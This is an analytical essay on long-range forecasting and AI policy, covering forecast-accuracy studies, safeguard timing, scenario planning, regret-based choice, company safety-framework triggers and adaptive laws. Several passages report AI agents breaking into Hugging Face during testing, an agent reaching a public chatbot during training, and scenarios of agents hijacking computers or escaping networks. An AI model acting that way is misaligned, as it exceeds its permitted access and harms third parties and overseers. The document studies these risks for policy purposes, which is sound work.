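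The first systematic evidence on longer periods came in 2022, when some questions Tetlock had asked in 1988 and 1997 reached their deadlines. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In both 1988 and 1997, forecasters had estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within five, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that particular borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

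Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts on a topic if they had worked on it professionally. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the events that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
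| Growth in the Brier score for each extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that came true | 77% | 76% |
| Non-experts' forecasts above 50% that came true | 55% | 73% |

Experts on nuclear weapons did clearly better than non-experts. Experts on borders did not, and error grew two and a half times as fast for borders as for weapons. On both topics, though, each group's average forecasts were better than simply giving every country the average rate of change. The researchers had calculated that rate with hindsight, which made it harder to beat. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to commentators, they called the nuclear experts' success as far as 25 years ahead the surprise finding. (Meliorism is their name for the view that skilled people can forecast some things and can learn to do it better.)

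Tetlock's team also tested how people extend a risk over time. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 10% chance every five years therefore becomes 19% over ten years and 41% over 25. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than the formula gives, and the nuclear experts came closest to it. This matters for policy because someone who thinks carefully about the next five years may still underestimate the probability over the next 25.

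The researchers acknowledge that they had few forecasters, that they deliberately chose things that change slowly, and that the 25 years were fairly calm. Nuclear experts, for example, had put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5%, while non-experts had put it at 13%. The experts scored better because there was no attack, but they would have scored worse if there had been one before 2007. A good record in quiet times is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster's low estimate of a catastrophe is right.

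Technology forecasts are closer to the subject of AI, but researchers have studied them less rigorously. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely before 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to judge which had happened. According to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate.

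Three of the panel's four best-rated forecasts, including the pervasive use of computers in business, were about computers or communications. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list. If they meant that they expected that many to come true, they were extremely overconfident.

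Even so, 45% may be a good result. Nobody asked other informed people in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is nothing to compare that figure with. A government that had prepared for all 100 innovations would have wasted more than half its effort, but it would have been ready for cheap worldwide communication.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a researcher named Mullins to do a larger check of old forecasts, which was published in 2018. It covered at least 400 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, taken from serious studies since about 1965. Mullins treated each one as a claim about when something would first happen, which led to some strange verdicts. In 1975, for instance, one source predicted which antennas would make up the ground stations for deep-space communication in 1985. The prediction was right about 1985, but the stations had had those antennas since 1972, so Mullins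 counted it as 13 years out. Open Philanthropy advised readers not to draw major conclusions from the study.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and researchers usually had no simple method, such as extending a trend, to compare the forecasts against. Most forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check the results.

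This lack of evidence doesn't show that long-range forecasting fails. Muehlhauser also lists some old forecasts that anyone can check, and a few look good. In 1972 one source predicted that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But anyone can pick out a few successes. Carbon dioxide levels, like nuclear programmes, may also be easier to forecast than most things, since the gas builds up steadily and the programmes take years of visible work.

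AI capabilities change quickly, and experts have badly misjudged some of them in forecasts of a year or less. The nuclear results therefore apply better to AI's physical infrastructure, such as power stations and chip factories, than to what a future model will be able to do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, similarly treats trends in compute and investment as real predictive signals but calls the methods for forecasting AGI immature.

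A ten-year forecast of AI capabilities themselves is unlikely to be more than a rough probability. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision it informs.

### Why the median is the wrong date to plan by

Suppose a government can build a safeguard against a dangerous AI capability. The safeguard takes seven years to build and costs 5. Without it, the capability would cause a loss of 100. The median forecast is that the capability will arrive in 25 years, but forecasters give some probability to earlier dates.

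| Capability arrives in | Chance | Start now | Start in 7 years | Start in 18 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 7 | 10% | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Years 8 to 14 | 20% | In time | Too late | Too late |
| Years 15 to 25 | 20% | In time | In time | Too late |
| Later or never | 50% | In time | In time | In time |
| **Average loss** | | **10** | **30** | **50** |

Starting now instead of in seven years protects people in years 8 to 14, when the capability has a 20% chance of arriving. That protection is worth 20 on average (20% of 100), while waiting could save at most 5, the cost of the safeguard. Starting now is therefore better, even though the median arrival is 25 years away.

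A government that worked back from the median would start in year 18 and finish in year 25, with a 50% chance of being too late. Most people lock their houses even when the chance of a burglary is lower than that.

The expert surveys that Cotton-Barratt summarised for the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee show how different the two approaches are. The experts gave AI an even chance of reaching human level in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of doing so in the 2020s. A seven-year project meant to be ready by 2045 could have started as late as 2038, but one meant to be ready for most of the 2020s had to start in 2016.

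In this example, starting now is worth the cost if the chance of arrival in years 8 to 14 is above 5%, so a forecast only has to be accurate enough to show whether the chance is above or below that threshold. If forecasters say 20% and the true chance is 8%, the government still makes the right decision. But forecasters do need to tell 8% from 2%, and Tetlock's long-range study cannot show whether experts can do that, because its answer scale went straight from zero to 10% and 65% of all the answers were zero.

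The weakest assumption in the example is that the safeguard will work. If a design made this early has only a one in five chance of suiting the capability that arrives, the benefit of starting now falls from 20 to 4, and the government should wait. Cotton-Barratt conceded that research on how to handle a technology gets easier as the technology gets closer, because researchers can work with real systems. He said he would consider it too early for such research on most technologies, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme.

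The arithmetic partly supports him. With a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the unreliable safeguard would be worth 40. But a large enough imagined loss can justify almost any project, and governments could prepare for many possible disasters. Someone proposing an early safeguard should therefore have to show why it would probably work on systems that do not exist yet, as well as how bad things could get without it.

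### Present problems and later ones

Long-range forecasts would matter less if solving today's problems also prepared governments for later ones. People who work on AI policy have argued about this for years, usually in terms of "near-term" versus "long-term" concerns.

The case for prioritizing present systems begins with people whom automated systems have already harmed. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a crude averaging formula, not advanced AI, to demand money that hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients did not owe. Nobody needed a forecast to know that this was wrong. In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that talk of imagined powerful AI distracts from exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies.

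This approach also provides faster feedback. A regulator that addresses a present problem can find out within a year or two whether the remedy worked and apply the lesson to the next problem, while someone who designs a remedy for 2045 may not get any feedback before then.

At the 2016 hearing, Richard Moyes of Article 36, which campaigns on weapons, gave another reason to keep the questions apart. His group worked on how militaries were already building sensors and algorithms into weapons, which he considered largely separate from the effects of a broader machine intelligence. A diplomat trying to write a weapons treaty might only lose support by adding a debate about AGI.

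People who prioritize risks decades ahead reply that the worst outcomes could be permanent. A government can at least partly repay a welfare recipient, but it could not undo the loss of control over AI systems more capable than people. They also argue that the field is neglected. When the chair asked Cotton-Barratt whether it was too early for research on making advanced systems understandable, he said the main problem was that too few people were doing it. An additional researcher can achieve more in a field with few others, if there is useful work to do.

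Nobody can check these estimates, and argument does not seem to bring people's views closer. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, even though participants were rewarded for sharing their best arguments.

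Early researchers may also prepare for the wrong systems. Witnesses in 2016 cited AlphaGo, which had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, as an example of advanced AI. A safeguard designed for a program that plays one game might have been of little use for a language model that answers questions on any subject.

Other researchers reject the division. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two camps have more in common than they think. Work on making systems reliable and understandable helps with both sets of problems, and the rules and institutions people create now will shape how they deal with later systems.

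Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), pointing out that the two labels mix up several questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they would be. Facial recognition, for example, already exists, but a government could use it to suppress opposition for decades. Someone who sorts problems into near-term and long-term might overlook this one, because the technology is near-term but its effects could be long-term.

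Their analysis clarifies the dispute, but an agency still has to decide how to spend its budget. Some work on present problems helps with future ones more than other work does. A team that tests hiring software for discrimination learns how to get access to a company's systems and how to design a fair test. Both skills would help it test a model for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't learn how to stop an AI agent from escaping a secure network. Clark's favourite example, measuring AI progress, carries over unusually well, so it is a poor guide to how well other work carries over.

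The EU planned its AI Act around how AI was used in 2021 and then had to rewrite it, which suggests that preparation for later systems does not happen by itself. It seems that agencies should prefer work that helps with both present and later systems, but must begin some preparation before a present problem justifies it.

### If the shortest forecasts are right

The strongest challenge to premise 5 is that five to twenty years is too far ahead. Some current forecasts have AI reaching or approaching human-level generality by October 2031, five years from October 2026. RAND's report says that credible forecasters, including leaders of AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years. The report, whose text language models drafted and RAND staff checked and revised, acknowledges that if they are right, events might overtake much of the preparation it recommends.

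If AGI arrives in 2028, a safeguard that takes seven years to build will be five years late even if a government starts now. A careful study of the 2040s would waste time, and might do harm by occupying people who could have been securing this year's models. Forecasts for 2040 might also be worthless because AI would have changed the pace of research, the economy and the institutions meant to use the forecasts.

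RAND answers that the possibility is "an argument for urgency", not a reason to give up preparing. But a government that acts urgently still has to decide what to do, and urgency shortens some delays much more than others. A minister can hire staff sooner but can't finish a seven-year project in two years through urgency alone.

Nobody knows that the shortest forecasts are right. In the safeguard example, suppose the chance that the capability arrives in the first seven years is 50% instead of 10%, and the other chances shrink in proportion. The capability then has an 11% chance of arriving in years 8 to 14, so starting now is still worth 11 against a cost of 5. The slow safeguard stops being worthwhile only if the chance of arrival in the first seven years rises above about 78%, and someone can take short timelines very seriously without being that confident.

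Short timelines do change what a government should buy first. Suppose a simpler measure is ready after only one year and reduces the loss from 100 to 70. If the 50% chance is spread evenly over the first seven years, the simpler measure would be in place for six of them and avert an expected loss of about 13. The slow safeguard would avert nothing before year 8. A government that could fund only one might reasonably choose the weaker measure, although it would have chosen the stronger one if it had expected the capability in the 2040s.

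Another reply is that a capability can arrive years before most of its consequences. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly organisations change, a government that was surprised by AGI in 2028 could still need a plan for employment in the late 2030s. This reply doesn't apply to a cyberattack or an AI agent that escapes during testing, because either could do harm before companies reorganise.

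The objection also exposes a gap in premise 5. The forecasts recommended there cover the next two years and five to twenty years ahead, but not years three and four. Some of the shortest AGI forecasts fall in that gap. The argument doesn't require leaving those years out, and a sensible plan would include them.

Clark compared OpenAI's informal contacts with other laboratories to the Wright brothers' aeroplane "held together with Scotch Tape", and the formal system he wanted to a jet engine. Staff at rival laboratories can start talking within weeks, so informal contact suits short timelines. But it relies on goodwill between competitors, who have the most reason to stop sharing information when one of them is about to make a large advance.

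## Making policy when forecasts disagree

A minister who asks when AI will be able to do most people's work can find median forecasts ranging from the early 2030s to 2098. Nobody will settle that disagreement before the next budget, but the minister can still test plans against several possible futures, choose a measure that does tolerably well in all of them, agree in advance how to respond to certain events, or write rules that are easy to revise.

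### Scenario planning

In scenario planning, a team writes several detailed stories about the future, and policymakers check how a proposed measure would work in each. The stories are not forecasts and usually carry no probabilities. The British government's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote five of them for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and published them as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). It consulted more than 70 experts and worked in five steps:

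1. The team listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI would improve itself and how much companies would invest.
2. It grouped them under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.
3. It described two extreme outcomes for each heading, which gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
4. It removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13.
5. Experts voted on these to help choose the final five, and the team turned each into a story with less extreme outcomes.

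The scores in the table run from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A 5 for access means almost anyone can get hold of the most advanced systems.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Open-source agents cause accidents and attacks | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Narrow systems and robots replace workers | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
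| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems; widespread fraud | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | One company claims to have built AGI | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Slow progress and bored investors | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science left new British policies out of its scenarios so that officials could try out their own. Suppose an official proposes safety tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. This might work in the Knife's Edge scenario, where one large company trains the most capable system. It would fail in Unpredictable Advanced AI, where open-source developers reach the frontier by combining smaller systems that need less compute. The official can learn when the rule would fail without knowing which future will arrive.

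By late 2026, events had matched parts of several scenarios. AI Disappoints included a collapse in investment in 2025, but the leading companies' revenue grew almost fivefold that year. Its account of firms struggling to put AI to use has been more accurate. In the Wild West scenario, cheap AI services from authoritarian states spread abroad in 2025, and DeepSeek's chatbot did top Apple's American download chart that January. In the same scenario, criminals start selling AI phishing tools in 2025, but they were already advertising one, WormGPT, in July 2023. AI Disrupts the Workforce has been less accurate, because the largest advances came in general models, and robots are still far behind.

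The most instructive mismatch concerns AI agents. In GO-Science's Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents pirate software and hijack other people's computers to complete their tasks. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But GO-Science had placed this behaviour in the late 2020s and blamed open-source developers, whereas these agents came from a leading company that was still testing them.

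None of the five scenarios combines high capability, tightly controlled access and poor safety. Both scenarios in which large companies control very capable AI have a safety score of 4 or 5. In Knife's Edge, people worry that the system might bypass its safeguards, but it hasn't yet done so. An official who tested plans only against these five scenarios could easily have concluded that dangerous agents were mainly an open-source problem.

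In *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, reduced this problem by giving each scenario two endings, so that officials can see which event separates them and watch for it. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control it. In "Plateau", a shortage of data slows progress by late 2026, and one company then gambles on a huge training run. In one ending, the run achieves little and people get used to modest, useful tools. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a similar model openly, and hackers remove its safeguards.

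Neither set of scenarios helps an official decide how much to spend on each danger. A policy that works in four scenarios out of five does not have an 80% chance of working, because nobody chose the scenarios for their likelihood. The choice of scenarios also affects how people react to them. GO-Science acknowledges that it deliberately left out any mostly favourable future. When it showed its scenarios to 32 members of the public, they put safety first and found the benefits of AI harder to imagine.

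### Robust choice

Robust choice adds a rule for picking one option. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed one version, which is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here means the loss from the chosen option minus the loss from the option that would have been best in the future that actually occurred.

Suppose a government can wait, build the capacity to test AI models, or require a strict licence for advanced ones. The table gives invented losses for each option under three rates of AI progress, with regrets in brackets.

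| | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 10 (5) | 40 (32) | 32 |
| Build testing capacity | 3 (3) | 5 (0) | 15 (7) | **7** |
| Strict licensing | 12 (12) | 10 (5) | 8 (0) | 12 |

If progress is fast, a government that waited loses 40. It would have lost only 8 with licensing, so its regret is 32. Testing capacity is the best option in only one of the three futures, but it is never far from the best, so it has the smallest maximum regret.

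That result depends on a guess about how well testing works when progress is fast. If the loss in that case were above 20, licensing would be the better choice; at 25 instead of 15, for example, the regret would be 17. Officials who can't say whether the true figure is nearer 15 or 25 have not really made a robust choice.

The result also depends on which options are listed, including ones nobody would choose. Suppose the list also included a ban on all new advanced models, with losses of 50, 40 and 0. The ban's largest regret is 50, so it ranks last. But because it is the best option under fast progress, it raises the regret for testing in that column from 7 to 15. Licensing, with a largest regret of 12, now ranks first. Someone who wanted licensing could therefore get it by adding a ban to the list.

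Above all, the method ignores probabilities, so the regret table leads to the same choice however likely slow, steady or fast progress is. If slow progress has an 80% chance, steady progress 15% and fast progress 5%, the average losses are 3.5 for waiting, 3.9 for testing and 11.5 for licensing, so waiting is slightly better than testing. If the chances are 10%, 20% and 70%, licensing is best.

Defenders of the method can reply that it is meant for cases where nobody agrees on the probabilities. Even then, people may agree on a range, which can be enough to choose a policy. If slow progress and steady progress are equally likely, testing capacity has the lowest average loss for any chance of fast progress up to 50%. An official who puts that chance at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 40% can therefore support the same policy.

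In AI policy, people have mostly used the idea without doing the arithmetic. RAND and GO-Science, for example, did not estimate the losses. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking trends, and forums for international coordination, on the grounds that all of these would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. GO-Science calls efforts to reduce bias, teach AI skills and strengthen international cooperation "low regret".

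These lists are sensible, but few people oppose most of what is on them. They help less with disputed choices, such as whether to allow open release of very capable models. RAND also warns against using a small chance of catastrophe to justify any precaution. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research. These losses are easy to leave out of a table because nobody can count research that never happened.

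### Triggers in company safety frameworks

A trigger is a measurable event that sets off a response committed to in advance. People who disagree about when AI will be able to help someone make a biological weapon may still agree on what to do if it can. AI companies have made such if-then commitments in their safety frameworks. A company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it and promises certain safeguards if a model has it.

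Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026.

OpenAI's framework has a High level and a Critical level for dangerous capabilities. On 18 August, Constantin reported that the company was revising the framework after GPT-6 Astra had come close to the Critical level for cyber capability (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). New monitoring added about 20% to compute costs. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It restricted the model's full cyber functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

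So the trigger led to a real restriction, which had some drawbacks. But OpenAI set the threshold, began rewriting the rules as its own model approached it, and judged whether the model had crossed it. An outsider can't easily tell whether the original rules would have been stricter in practice.

Some of the strongest measures that year followed incidents rather than a model crossing a set threshold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), TechCrunch linked the training pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Frameworks that cover only capabilities listed in advance will miss some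 events that call for a response.

Anthropic's case is about whether a company will keep a costly promise. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that the company would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

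Anthropic argued that if it paused and its competitors did not, less careful developers would take the lead. It also said the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Many of the stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

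The old pledge was weaker than many people thought. From the second version on, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself. Critics believe Anthropic broke its word, and Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless.

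Williams and Freund were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still think the change makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the retreat without the new reports. Their case for honesty is sound, but in making it they concede that a company's promise to stop is unreliable when stopping would help its rivals. Anthropic's later clarification that it remains free to pause is not a promise to do so.

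### When nobody can measure the trigger

A trigger also depends on a test that can show whether a model has reached the threshold. One of Anthropic's old thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling out the ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, AI that could double the rate of progress.

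Public measures have the same weakness. One of RAND's suggested signals for rethinking policy is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. Three working weeks is about 120 hours, and METR already considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours.

In December 2026, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore miss much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from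 tests on its private code.

Companies can reduce the danger by treating an inconclusive test as a reason to stop. Under the usual if-then rule, a company stops if a test shows that a model is dangerous, so it can continue after an inconclusive one. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, requires good evidence before the company continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI admits that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

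Even a perfectly accurate test has to give a company enough time to build safeguards. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous when AI can handle tasks of a certain length, and the length it can handle doubles every four months. The company tests every six months and needs a year to build safeguards. If a model passes the trigger just after a test, the company won't find out for six months, and the safeguards won't be ready for another year. In those 18 months, the task length grows by a factor of about 23, so the trigger has to be set at about 1/23 of the dangerous length. If the doubling time is seven months, about 1/6 is enough.

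A company can therefore make policy without forecasting when AI will reach a given capability, but it still needs to forecast how fast AI will improve. Anthropic's early policy called for a sixfold safety margin as it scaled up its models. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, because its methods couldn't yet predict the margin with confidence.

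Another reason RAND is wary of automatic triggers is that the significance of a threshold often looks different once a model has crossed it. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. RAND therefore recommends using triggers to reopen a decision, not to make it automatically. This avoids foolish responses to badly chosen thresholds, but it also restores the discretion that a prior commitment was supposed to remove.

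### Rules that adapt

Legislators can accept that their first rules will be partly wrong and make those rules easier to correct. The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review the law's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission can also change the law's compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months.

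California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has a slower procedure. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the one that sets its compute threshold, but only the legislature can change them. This gives elected legislators more control but makes the law more likely to become outdated.

New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). Williams and Freund note that all three laws built on company safety frameworks.

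| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold for the strictest duties | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |

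Reporting duties are useful under almost any forecast, because they let a regulator learn what is happening before it has to decide what to do. In California, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Reporting on internal use matters because AI agents have already caused harm before their release.

SB 53 also gives company frameworks some legal force. A large developer must publish a framework, and the state can fine it for breaking its own rules. But the developer chooses its thresholds, and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal obligations, so even such a law might not have stopped it from dropping its pledge to pause.

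Audits can check whether a company's reports are true. The EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to examine the riskiest models, with some exceptions. California only requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators. Under its own policy, Anthropic has a third party check each year whether it followed its main procedures. An auditor who checks procedures can confirm that the company wrote its risk report on time, but not that the report assessed the risk correctly.

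A rule that is easy to tighten is also easy to loosen. The EU, for example, used its 2026 amendment to postpone the high-risk duties. Anthropic went through five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Some of the changes corrected unclear wording or strengthened outside review, as an adaptable policy should allow. But frequent revision makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a change corrects the policy or weakens it, so a requirement to publish the reasons is worthwhile.

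### Which decisions can wait

A decision can wait for a trigger if people can then carry it out before the harm occurs. A company can restrict a model's cyber functions within days, so it doesn't need to decide years ahead which model will require this. But it needs to have working tests and the technical means to restrict access in place before the trigger.

| Decision | When to make it | Method |
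|---|---|---|
| Restrict a dangerous function or stop a training run | When a test or incident shows the danger | Trigger |
| Change a reporting threshold or the list of high-risk uses | Every year or two | Adaptive rule |
| Hire testers and secure legal access to unreleased models | Now, whatever the forecast | Robust choice |
| Negotiate a treaty or build secure computing facilities | Five to twenty years before the need | Scenario planning, then robust choice |

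Waiting for a trigger does not work for a project that takes seven years. If AI's task horizon kept doubling every four months, it would double 21 times in that period, growing about two-million-fold. A trigger that left seven years to act would have to be set so far below the dangerous level that reaching it would be uninformative. Policymakers have to start these projects on a judgement about what might happen, and they can at least use scenarios to check whether a project would be useful in more than one future.

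Some decisions also have to be made before any trigger, even though they are quick to carry out, because nobody can reverse them. For example, once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy, so a government or company that wants to prevent the open release of a dangerous model must test it beforehand.

Helping workers requires both early preparation and waiting for evidence. RAND suggests that governments can wait for signs such as job losses or falling wages before they expand support for workers. But it points out that retraining programmes and more generous unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. A government could pass the law and build the payment system now, then tie the start of payments to employment figures.
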